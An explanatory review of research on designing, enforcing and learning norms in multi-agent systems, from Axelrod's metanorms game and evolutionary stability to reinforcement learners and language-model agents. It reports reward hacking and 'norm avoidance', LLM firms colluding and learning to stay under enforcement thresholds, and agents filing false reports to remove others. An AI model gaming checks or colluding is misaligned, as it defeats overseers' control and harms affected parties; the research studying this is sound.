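Some agents may not comply with a norm even if compliance is in every agent's interest. The message announcing the norm may get lost, or one of the agents may be a computer virus. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) therefore ask how much non-compliance a norm can tolerate. In their model, each transition between states belongs to one agent. If only a certain group complies, the designer deletes the forbidden transitions that belong to its members and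 keeps all the others. The norm still works if the designer's objective holds in the remaining model.

They define three terms:

- A group is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the other agents do.
- A group is necessary if the objective never holds unless all its members comply.
- The resilience of a norm is the largest number k such that the objective holds whichever k agents ignore the norm.

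The same definitions apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the joint total in a round is 6 plus 3 for each agent that cooperates. Suppose the norm is "do not defect" and the designer wants a joint total of at least 9. One complying agent is enough, so the norm's resilience is 1. If the designer wants a total of 12, both agents have to comply and the resilience is 0. A designer who reports a norm's resilience should therefore also report the objective.

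Ågotnes and colleagues use the example of a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The agents take turns and pick up one item at a time. Under the norm, an agent that holds everything it needs must return it all on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to keep getting everything it needs, however long the system runs.

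If a ignores the norm, it can keep the printer from b forever, and b can do the same to a, so both are necessary. They are not sufficient, because c and d could each keep a scanner and leave none for b. If either c or d also complies, one scanner stays in circulation, so {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are both sufficient. The norm still works if only c or only d violates it, but its resilience is 0 because a alone can defeat it. If a leaves the conference, b has the printer to itself, any two of the remaining three agents are sufficient, and the resilience rises to 1. The list of sufficient groups is more useful here than the resilience because it shows the designer which agents to watch, namely the two that share the printer.

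If the objective is that something must happen on every path, more compliance cannot defeat it, because deleting transitions only removes paths. A designer can therefore quickly check whether a group is sufficient by testing the case in which nobody else complies. But if the objective is that something should remain possible, more compliance may remove the only path that leads to it. The designer may then have to check every larger group that contains the original one. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, which makes it about as hard as an NP-complete problem.

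What a system can tolerate sometimes depends on a combination of conditions that a number or a single group can't describe. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works, and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works too. They introduce a logic that lets a designer write such conditions and check them with a program.

None of this predicts which agents will comply. The norm "do not defect" has a resilience of 1, so the agents still get a joint total of 9 if one of them ignores it. But two self-interested agents playing a single round would both ignore it and get a total of 6.

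### When agents have to punish each other

A designer can make compliance worthwhile with a fine, but someone has to catch the violators and impose it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), asked whether agents would do this themselves if punishing others cost them something. His norms game has 20 players, and each gets four chances to defect per generation. Every chance comes with its own probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any other given player will see the defection. The payoffs are:

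- A defector gains 3, and every other player loses 1.
- Each punishment costs the defector 9 and the punisher 2.

A player has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight levels from 0 to 1. It defects whenever S is lower than its boldness. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After each generation, players who score at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below have none, and the rest have one. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, with occasional random mutations.

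The payoffs show what selection should do. If the average vengefulness is V, a defection gains the defector an average of

3 − 19 × 9 × S × V

because any of the other 19 players may see and punish it. When V is 1/2, defecting pays only if S is below 3.5%, so bold players do badly. But punishing costs 2 points and earns nothing, so vengeful players also do worse than lenient ones whenever there is someone to punish. Once V falls below 3.5%, a player that takes every chance to defect outscores one that never does.

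Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, and two with little of either. Only one ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, the result closest to a norm against defection.

He then added a metanorm, which requires players to punish those who fail to punish violations. A player that sees a defection and lets it pass now risks a punishment of 9 from each player who notices, and each punisher loses 2. Since 18 players might notice, a player that lets a defection pass loses an average of 18 × 9 × S × V, while one that punishes it loses 2. When V is 1/2, punishing leads to the smaller loss if S is above about 2.5%. All five runs of this metanorms game ended with high vengefulness and low boldness.

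However, Axelrod used the same trait for both kinds of punishment. A player also loses 2 points by punishing someone who let a defection pass, and nobody punishes a player for failing to do so. If players could be strict with defectors but lenient with those who let defections pass, they would save points and the metanorm would lose its support.

### What longer simulations found

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both of Axelrod's games and found that his results were unreliable. They could get the opposite results by running the model for longer, changing some parameters slightly or replacing some arbitrary assumptions. They recommend running such simulations many times and for many periods, exploring a wide range of parameters and supporting the results with mathematical analysis.

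*Axelrod's metanorms models* treats each simulation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. With mutation, the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run doesn't depend on where it started. A population whose members all have the same traits can never change without mutation. Calculating these long-run shares directly is impractical because 20 players, each with one of 64 combinations of traits, can form about 8 × 10¹⁸ different populations. A single run can estimate the shares if it is long enough, but 100 generations may show little more than how the population moves away from its starting point.

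Full compliance can also weaken an established norm. Once nobody defects, nobody has to punish, so a lenient player scores as well as a vengeful one. Mutations can then lower the average vengefulness without affecting scores. If vengefulness falls far enough, a bold mutant can defect with little risk, and its descendants spread.

Later researchers have changed two unrealistic features of Axelrod's model. Reproduction by score amounts to copying the traits of successful players, but an agent in an online market can't see another agent's private strategy, so in the revised version each agent learns from its own results. Axelrod's players can also punish someone for ignoring a defection that the punisher did not see. In the revised version, a player can do this only after seeing the original defection. These changes make the model easier to apply to real systems, but also reduce the number of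 players who can enforce the metanorm.

### Punishment as a calculated choice

Montes coded a smaller version of the game in the Action Situation Language, with one player who may defect, a monitor and, optionally, a metamonitor. The payoffs are Axelrod's, and the monitor sees a defection with probability 0.6. If the monitor punished every defection it saw, defecting would earn the player 3 − 0.6 × 9 = −2.4, and the player would comply. But the software works backward from the end of the game, where punishing lowers the monitor's payoff by 2 and gains it nothing, so the monitor never punishes and the player defects.

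Adding the metamonitor doesn't change the result. It sees the monitor's failure to punish with probability 0.6. If it then imposed the threatened loss of 9, the monitor would lose 5.4 on average, which is more than the 2 it saves by not punishing. But the metamonitor would lose 2 by punishing the monitor, so it doesn't punish either. A further monitor would face the same choice.

Axelrod's simulations could reach a different result because his players inherit vengefulness rather than deciding case by case whether punishing would benefit them. Mintz-Woo (2010), in *R. Axelrod*, points out that norms in Axelrod's sense are not necessarily best responses. Axelrod identifies a norm by how people usually behave, and treats its existence as a matter of degree. Montes's result also depends on the game being played once. If the same agents met repeatedly, a monitor might punish now to prevent later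 defections.

### Milder ways to enforce a norm

If punishment is too burdensome, agents might be able to enforce a norm by showing disapproval. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tests this in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. Agents move between their homes, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. The norm prohibits infected agents from entering public places.

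A healthy agent that notices a violation can force the violator into quarantine, send a message warning of this penalty, or give a hint, such as acting coldly. In the four societies where agents react at all, the total chance of a reaction is 38%. In one of these, every reaction is a quarantine. In the others, quarantines make up 20 points of the 38, and messages, emotions or hints make up the rest. The results are averages over 20 runs:

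| Reactions | Infected agents who stay home | Vaccinated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| Quarantine and messages | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Quarantine and emotions | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 94% | 2% |

The society with hints did best on every measure, and its agents learned to stay home sooner. But its compliance was only three percentage points higher than with quarantine alone, which is too small a gap to explain the difference in deaths. Much of that difference probably comes from vaccination, which the norm doesn't require. The norm may even have discouraged vaccination in some societies, since the clinic counts as a public place and observers mistake one healthy agent in five for a sick one.

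The experiment also changed more than how mild the reactions were. Agents that receive hints feel guilt or pleasure about their own behaviour and learn to expect a possible penalty. Agents that receive messages have only the expectation, and those that receive emotions have only the feelings. Emotions without the expectation led to more deaths than quarantine alone, so milder reactions are not better in themselves. Hints may have helped because they combine the feelings with the expectation.

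All these reactions were honest and every agent could understand them, but Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that people may deceive each other or withhold information. They kept quarantine in every society that had hints, so the experiment supports replacing some sanctions with milder reactions but not removing sanctions altogether. This agrees with an earlier study by Andrighetto and others, which they cite, in which both people and simulated agents cooperated more, and more steadily, when punishment came with a message about the norm.

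Only discouraging violations may overlook a good reason for them. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that first assesses the type of disobedience. It sanctions some disobedient agents but also logs their refusal as a sign that the norm may need reform. It sanctions trolls too, but excludes them from the reform process.

### When agents copy what works

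A norm needs no enforcement if it already benefits the agents who follow it. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) look for such norms in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, using an idea from evolutionary biology. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone else follows it, an agent earns more by following it too than by switching to an alternative. If both choices earn the same, the norm is still stable as long as it earns more than the alternative against agents who follow the alternative.

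In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, "do not defect" fails this test and constant defection passes, because defecting always earns more.

Morales and colleagues' program doesn't need a payoff table in advance. It watches simulated cars cross a junction and does the following:

1. When two cars collide, it records what each could see one step earlier and treats that situation as a game. The car on the left has one role and the car on the right has the other.
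2. It creates a norm for every combination of roles that it could prohibit from going forward. With two cars, the norms are never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way.
3. It distributes these norms evenly among the cars and records the rewards that each combination brings. A car gets 0 for a collision, 0.7 for avoiding one but having to stop, and 1 for moving on safely. Recent rewards count for more than old ones.
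4. It calculates each norm's fitness from these rewards and from how common the norms are. Norms with above-average fitness then become more common, and the others become rarer.

The last step uses a formula called the replicator equation:

new share = old share + old share × (fitness − average fitness)

In the worked example, half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. Cars that never give way have a fitness of 0.25 and cars that give way to the right have a fitness of 0.60, so the average is 0.425. The share that gives way to the right rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.425) = 0.5875. The program repeats these steps until the shares stop changing.

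When exactly one car should stop, a norm can last if neither car gains by breaking it. Giving way to the right meets this condition. The car on the left gets 0.7 for stopping and would get 0 for going, while the car on the right gets 1 for going and would get 0.7 for stopping. The same holds for giving way to the left. If everyone always gives way, however, a car can get 1 instead of 0.7 by going. If nobody gives way, a car can get 0.7 instead of 0 by stopping.

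Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, which took an average of 54 rounds to settle and identified 64 different games. Where one car should stop, 49% of the results were to give way to the right and 51% to give way to the left. Where both should stop, for example because of an accident ahead, the cars always learned to do so. When following another car that might or might not stop, they learned to keep a safe distance in 90% of cases and to take the risk in 10%. (A table in the paper reverses these two figures, but its later results agree with the text.)

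Another 100 simulations started with every car following a set of norms from the first experiment. The program kept introducing cars with random alternative norms for 400 rounds, and the original norms prevailed every time.

The published fitness formula would make this test too easy, because it multiplies each reward by the shares of both norms involved, including the norm whose fitness is being calculated. A norm followed by 1% of cars would therefore have almost no fitness, however well those cars did. The program probably worked differently, because if the norms started with equal shares, the published formula would favour always giving way even where only one car should stop, and none of the simulations ended that way.

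Agents can settle on stable norms that work badly. When Morales and colleagues lowered the reward for stopping to 0, the cars adopted norms under which they never gave way, and avoided no collisions. When the researchers raised it to 1, the same as for moving on, the cars always gave way and stood still indefinitely. Both populations had settled on norms that suited the rewards. The method finds norms that agents will keep, but it can't make cars avoid collisions if their rewards give them no reason to. The researchers plan to add sanctions for such cases.

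Their cars also always obey the norm they currently hold, though they can replace it with a more successful one. The simulations therefore show only that norm adoption lasts, because compliance with the adopted norm is assumed.

### When agents act on a signal

Giving way to the right works because each driver can see which side the other car is on. A traffic light provides similar information where the road does not. Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay (2019) modelled norms that prescribe how players act on random signals. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates their theory for learning agents.

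Signals of this kind cannot help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Alpha infers from its signal about Beta's next move, it still gains 3 by defecting. Puelma Touzel instead uses the game of chicken, in which two cars approach a crossing and the best action depends on what the other does:

| | Other car stops | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Go | 3.5 | 0 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the player choosing the row. Without a signal, the game has an equilibrium in which each car stops with probability 2/3. Each action then earns 2.33 on average, and the cars crash one time in nine.

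Now suppose each driver sees only their own light, and the lights show red and red, red and green, or green and red, each with probability 1/3. The norm is to stop on red and go on green.

- A driver who sees green knows that the other has red and will stop. Going earns 3.5 and stopping earns 3.
- A driver who sees red knows only that the other light is equally likely to be red or green. Stopping earns an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and going earns (3.5 + 0)/2 = 1.75.

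Following the lights is a correlated equilibrium because neither driver can gain by disobeying them if the other driver obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent. With the lights, the average payoff is (3 + 1 + 3.5)/3 = 2.5, and the cars never crash.

It may seem wasteful to show both drivers red. But if exactly one light were always green, the average payoff would be only 2.25, less than without a signal. Both cars stopping is the best outcome for the pair, so the average rises as double red becomes more common. This works only up to a point. If both lights are red more than half the time, a driver who sees red is so confident that the other will stop that it pays to go. With double red exactly half the time, the average payoff is 2.625. (The payoff matrix in Puelma Touzel's paper agrees with this, but a formula in the text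 wrongly makes the average fall as double red becomes more common.)

In Morsky and Akçay's theory, a norm includes both an instruction and a belief about how others act. An agent adopts it only if the instruction is a best response to the belief. With the three equally likely pairs of lights, the best responses are:

| Belief about the other driver | Best response |
|---|---|
| always stops | always go |
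| always goes | always stop |
| follows the light | follow the light |
| does the opposite of the light | always stop |

There are 16 ways to pair an instruction with a belief, and only these four satisfy the condition. Puelma Touzel counts 12, but that count includes "always go, and expect others to go", which makes a crash certain. Following the light is the only norm whose belief stays true when everyone adopts the norm. Morsky and Akçay call such norms consistent, and prove that an evolutionarily stable norm must be consistent.

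Puelma Touzel uses the replicator equation to study how populations reach such a norm. Nearly all starting populations end up following the lights when double red is common, but a substantial share end up going on red and stopping on green when it is rarer. That behaviour is also consistent with these payoffs if double red occurs less than a fifth of the time, because going on red then rarely leads to a crash and double green never occurs. A population can therefore learn to use the signal without learning its intended meaning.

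Puelma Touzel suggests that agents could use what another pair did in the previous round as their signal, so a designer need not supply one. If everyone follows these signals, each round reproduces the pattern of actions that the next round needs. But this can only preserve a useful pattern that the population already has.

### Why a norm can pass one test and fail another

The table below applies the tests to two norms. The designer wants "do not defect" to produce a joint total of at least 9 in a single round, and "give way to the right" to prevent collisions where one car should stop.

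| Test | How agents change | "Do not defect" | "Give way to the right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | some ignore the norm, for any reason | tolerates one violator | tolerates none |
| Nash equilibrium | each works out its best action | fails | passes |
| Evolutionary stability | they copy norms that earn more | fails | passes |
| Correlated equilibrium | each works out its best action from its signal | fails with any signal | passes, with the other car's position as the signal |

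"Do not defect" is more resilient than "give way to the right" because one cooperator is enough to reach the objective, but no self-interested agent wants to be that cooperator. Every driver wants to give way to the right if others do, but a single driver who ignores the norm can cause a crash. Designers who expect faulty agents should therefore care most about resilience, and those who expect selfish agents should care more about incentives.

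The assumption about selfish agents also needs care, because peer punishment can last for a while among agents who inherit a tendency to punish, but not among agents who calculate whether each punishment benefits them. The same agents may behave in both ways at different times, for instance by punishing out of habit until what they lose by it becomes obvious.

The number of agents who change at once matters too. Equilibrium tests cover one agent switching alone, and evolutionary stability covers a small group. If every car gives way either to the right or to the left, cars that follow the more common norm do better, so a norm of giving way to the right survives when only a minority switches to the left. If more than half the cars switched together, perhaps because a manufacturer updated their software, the rest would do better to switch too.

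## Norms for learning agents and language models

The cars in the junction simulations chose from a list of norms that a program had written, but reinforcement learners and language models have no such list. A reinforcement learner works out how to act by trial and error, so the designer influences it mainly through its reward. A language model has already learned patterns of behavior from its training text, and the designer can train it further or state the norm in its instructions. Either kind of agent may learn something other than the norm the designer intended.

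### Norms as rewards

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are 9, 6, 3 and 0 each divided by 3 and increased by 1. In each round, defecting instead of cooperating therefore always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2.

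Each learner sees only the two moves of the previous round. For each of the four possible pairs of moves, it keeps an estimate, called Q, of the reward each action will eventually bring. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new Q = old Q + 0.01 × (reward + 0.9 × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Every Q starts at 0. The learner acts at random at first, then takes the action with the higher Q more and more often, until it always does so by the end of 10,000 rounds. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times.

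A selfish learner's reward is its own payoff. The other five learners get a moral reward instead:

| Learner | Reward | Both cooperate | Only the learner cooperates | Only the learner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | joint payoff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or −5 | 0 or −5 |
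| Equality | 1 − (gap between payoffs / joint payoff) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The deontological reward encodes the norm "do not defect against a partner who has just cooperated". It resembles the conditional psychological cost described earlier, but it depends on the partner's last move, which the learner has seen, rather than the current move, which the learner would have to guess.

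The selfish learner always ended up defecting. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners cooperated with every opponent, including each other, so the selfish learner exploited them in every run. The table shows why three of these four cooperated even with a defector. Against a constant defector, cooperating brings the utilitarian learner 5 instead of 4, the kindness learner 5 instead of 0 and the mixed learner 0.7 instead of 0.5.

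The deontological learner, by contrast, gets 0 after its partner defects, whatever it does. It can avoid all later penalties by cooperating, so both actions keep a Q-value of exactly 0. Its reward doesn't favour cooperating with a defector, so the program must have broken the tie that way. If the program had broken the tie the other way, the learner would have played tit-for-tat, complied just as well and avoided exploitation. Tennant and colleagues conclude that simple norm-based rewards produce cooperative agents that are easy to exploit, but for this norm the result seems to come from how the program breaks ties.

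The equality learner does best by matching its partner. Two equality learners defected against each other in half of the runs, since mutual defection brings the same reward as mutual cooperation. The equality learner also exploited the other moral learners in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, because the learner slowly moved to full cooperation with more rounds. After 10,000 rounds, though, it had produced less equality than the four cooperative learners.

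The selfish learners settled on mutual defection, the worse of two equilibria, although self-interest could have sustained cooperation. Multiplying future rewards by 0.9 has the same effect as a 0.9 chance of another round, and self-interest can sustain cooperation when that chance is at least 1/2. In a version of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, two selfish learners cooperated in 21% of runs.

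Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later extended the approach from pairs to mixed populations in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. A learner may also find a way around a norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. The deontological norm allows this, because a learner that was also rewarded for scoring points could escape the penalty by getting its partner to defect first.

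### Training a language model on the dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the same idea to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open language model. Each prompt contained a payoff table, the previous round's moves, and an instruction to answer `action1` or `action2` without explaining. It did not mention the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3.

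The model played short batches of rounds against tit-for-tat or against another model in training. After each batch, an algorithm made the better-rewarded answers more likely. Training lasted 1,000 batches, and Tennant and colleagues repeated it five times for each of four rewards:

- the model's own points
- the joint points
- a penalty of 3 for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated
- the model's own points minus that penalty

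Any answer other than the two actions brought a penalty of 6.

The model trained on its own points learned to defect. Defection is not a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat in a repeated game, although Tennant and colleagues call it a classic one, because tit-for-tat responds to cooperation by cooperating in the next round. Training probably credited each answer only with the points from its own round, so points from later rounds had no influence.

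The model trained on joint points learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. The model trained on the penalty alone soon stopped defecting against cooperators almost completely. The model trained on both points and the penalty also avoided this, but cooperated only about half the time. That rate would be expected if each answer counts only for its own round. After the partner cooperates, defecting gains 1 point but incurs a penalty of 3, so the model should cooperate. After the partner defects, defecting carries no penalty, so the model should defect. This strategy is tit-for-tat, and two players who follow it from a random pair of starting moves cooperate half the time on average.

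Tennant and colleagues also trained a model for 500 batches with its own points as the reward, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The model defected somewhat less after the switch, and in later tests it played much like models trained only with moral rewards.

### How far the behaviour carried over

Tennant and colleagues tested what the models had learned by having them play a random opponent in the dilemma and four other games, with the new labels `action3` and `action4`. They measured moral regret, the highest moral reward the model could have received minus the moral reward it received.

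The model trained on the penalty had very little regret by that standard in any of the five games. It mostly defected after a defection, whereas the 2023 deontological learner always cooperated. Both comply with the norm, which doesn't cover how to respond to a defection.

The model trained on joint points cooperated almost regardless of the game. This works in the prisoner's dilemma, but the model did worse in another game, where the joint total is highest when players defect. It had learned to cooperate rather than to raise the joint total. Measured by the penalty, it still did as well as the model trained on the penalty, because an agent that always cooperates cannot betray a cooperator. Perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a norm if cooperating every time would produce the same compliance.

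The action labels are another problem, because the models' behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of `action1` and `action2`. The models had therefore learned to associate a meaning with the labels themselves. The new labels only partly avoid this problem. Cooperation had the lower number in both training and the test, so a preference for the lower number would also have carried over.

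*Pedagogical Games* reports that training a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player reciprocity game, may therefore be poorly suited to teaching norms, though it may still be good for studying them.

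### A written norm and an enforced one

Telling a language model about a norm is much easier than training the model, but its response can depend on the setting. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game under several moral framings, such as green production and privacy protection. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, possibly because the latter allows partial contributions, which can count as partly moral.

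Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written norm with an enforced one. In their market, two firms run by language models decide each round how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good falls as its total output rises (Cournot competition). The firms cannot talk to each other. Lin and others had earlier found that language models tend to divide such a market, with each firm taking over the good it makes more cheaply.

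The norm obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three regimes:

- **No norm:** the firms just maximise profit.
- **Written norm:** every prompt includes a fixed text that forbids collusion and market division, with no sanction.
- **Enforced norm:** a public "governance graph" lists the states a firm can be in, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and what moves it from one to another. One program checks quantities and market shares against fixed thresholds, and another applies the sanctions. Each prompt tells the firms their current status.

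A fine is 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that behaves better for two rounds earns a credit towards a lower fine. The norm follows Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, and its "or else" clause refers to a step in the graph.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each other. Each of these six pairings had 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The measure of collusion combines how unevenly the firms share each good with how far each firm specialises in one good, both relative to the market's Nash equilibrium. It assigns each run a tier from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

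| | No norm | Written norm | Enforced norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written norm made little difference on average. It seemed to help with Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The enforced norm lowered the tier in all six pairings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this to deterrence, which requires the expected sanction to be at least as large as the extra profit from dividing the market, just as the expected fine in the dilemma has to exceed 3.

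Firms still violated the norm when it was enforced. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. The comparison also does not show how much the fines contributed, because firms under the enforced norm also received regular notices about their status and advice on how to recover it.

The tiers also measure how firms divide the market, which is not the same as compliance or harm. In the market Lin and others used, two firms sell two goods, and each firm has the lower cost for one of them. Each unit of a good costs one firm 40 and the other 50, and the good's price is 100 minus half its total output. At the Nash equilibrium, the lower-cost firm makes 46.7 units of a good, the other makes 26.7, and the price is 63.3. Lin and others often saw a split of about 80 to 5 instead. That split counts as severe collusion under the tiers, but buyers would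 be better off with it because the price is only 57.5. Each firm earns about the same as at the equilibrium (1,438 a round, compared with 1,444).

A firm could also score well just by learning to stay below the thresholds, because the program sanctions the same kinds of concentration that the tiers measure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this behavior.

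### When agents report each other

A central program can easily watch two firms, but watching thousands of agents with different owners is much harder. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) therefore lets agents report each other, with removal from the system as the sanction. An agent loses nothing by reporting another, unlike a punisher in Axelrod's game.

The simulated agents marketed products on social media, competed for users as chatbots, or ran fishing businesses that shared a lake. Each prompt stated norms adapted from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards and the United Nations code for responsible fishing. Each simulation had 4 to 64 agents, all based on the model Qwen3-Next, and lasted 15 rounds.

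Half the agents in each population were likely to break the norms. Some were instructed to win at all costs. Others were prompted to comply but had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and they broke the norms more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code. To measure compliance, Ye and Steinhardt had GPT-5 mini judge each agent's recent actions. A more expensive judge reached the same verdict on 81–89% of the agents.

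In the simplest scheme, any report removed the agent it named. Norm-breaking agents exploited this, and in five of twelve settings the scheme separated violators from compliant agents less well than random removal would have. The sturdier schemes follow four principles:

- Check a report before acting on it.
- Judge a reporter by its whole record, because honest agents also make mistakes.
- Let a false report lower an agent's standing by more than an accurate one raises it, and by more each time.
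- Give unreliable reporters less influence instead of removing them.

The scheme that combines these principles gives each agent a reliability of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is its number of accurate reports, f its number of false ones, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers this to 0.33 and a second to 0.17. The agent would then need 6 accurate reports to return to 2/3 after one false report, and 18 after two. A report from an agent with low reliability no longer triggers a check by itself, which can also save computation.

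Ye and Steinhardt score each scheme by how well it separates violators from compliant agents, relative to random removal, which scores 1. The combined scheme scored between 1.8 and 4.5 and came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. A harsher scheme, which removed an agent for a single false report, scored between 0.7 and 6.8. A designer who does not know what kind of agents to expect would do better with the combined scheme.

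Incentives to report honestly also matter. In the fishery, where every agent suffers if one overfishes, even the agents trained on bad advice gave mostly accurate reports.

For these scores, an agent counts as a violator if it breaks a norm even once in the simulation, so an agent with a 5% chance of a slip in each round has a 54% chance of being classed with agents that break the norms constantly. The scores measure which agents a scheme removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent comply.

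### Norms a model cannot already know

Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about honest advertising and overfishing. *NormGym* tests whether models can discover norms they have never encountered. Its 50 invented norms govern such things as which door to leave by, which turns an agent may move on, what shape a queue takes and who may claim a seat first.

A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place where one of these norms applies to everyone. It has 200 steps to learn the norm. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red mark visible to everyone, and at least one of the other agents always breaks it. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks using its final written statement of the norm, which it can no longer revise. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm always finishes the task and never complies. Joint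 success again means finishing the task without a violation.

| | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Task success, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People, best attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

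GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rate doubles when it knows the norm, so most of its failures come from not working out what the norm is. None of the four smaller open models exceeded 4%. The figure for people overstates their performance because it uses the best of about four attempts at each norm.

The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a norm that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpenalized violations of this supposed norm, but revised it only after being penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

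An agent that learns this way has to break a norm to discover it. In the dilemma with a one-in-two chance of detection, it would defect twice on average before its first fine, and it might need more than one fine to identify the norm. Training helped only a little. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on other norms of the same type improved from 0% to at most 13.7%, and still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

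Models do much better with familiar norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked five models about short stories involving norms such as knocking before entering, not littering and keeping one's place in a queue. The two best, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, answered more than 96% of the questions about written stories correctly, though all the models did worse with comic strips. GPT-4o also wrote the stories, which may have raised its score.

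Queues appear in both studies. In *NormGym*, where a queue might have to form a zigzag or a staircase, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rate on queueing norms was 20.8%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the model answers questions in one test and has to act in the other. But they show that a model's knowledge of ordinary queueing is a weak predictor of how it will behave where the custom is unusual.

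### Familiar games and supplied stakes

The same doubt applies to experiments with well-known games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that a model told it is in a "public goods game" will probably recognise the game from its training data. Its cooperation may then reflect what people have written about such games.

Hiding a game's name may not stop a language model from recognising it. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, the models faced the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle about when to visit a bar that is often crowded. Changing the name to "Bar" did not alter their behaviour, but they may still have recognised the structure. Tennant and colleagues' prompt has the same weakness, because the ranking of payoffs in its table identifies the prisoner's dilemma without the name.

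The other concern is that prompts specify what models should pursue. In many experiments, researchers tell models to collect as many points as they can. Anagnou and Salge argue that the results then follow largely from the payoffs and don't show what norms models would form without a score. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal", for example, might also try to help the supplier. Tennant and colleagues told models to get the highest possible score even when training rewarded something else, so the morally trained models had in effect learned to disregard part of their instructions.

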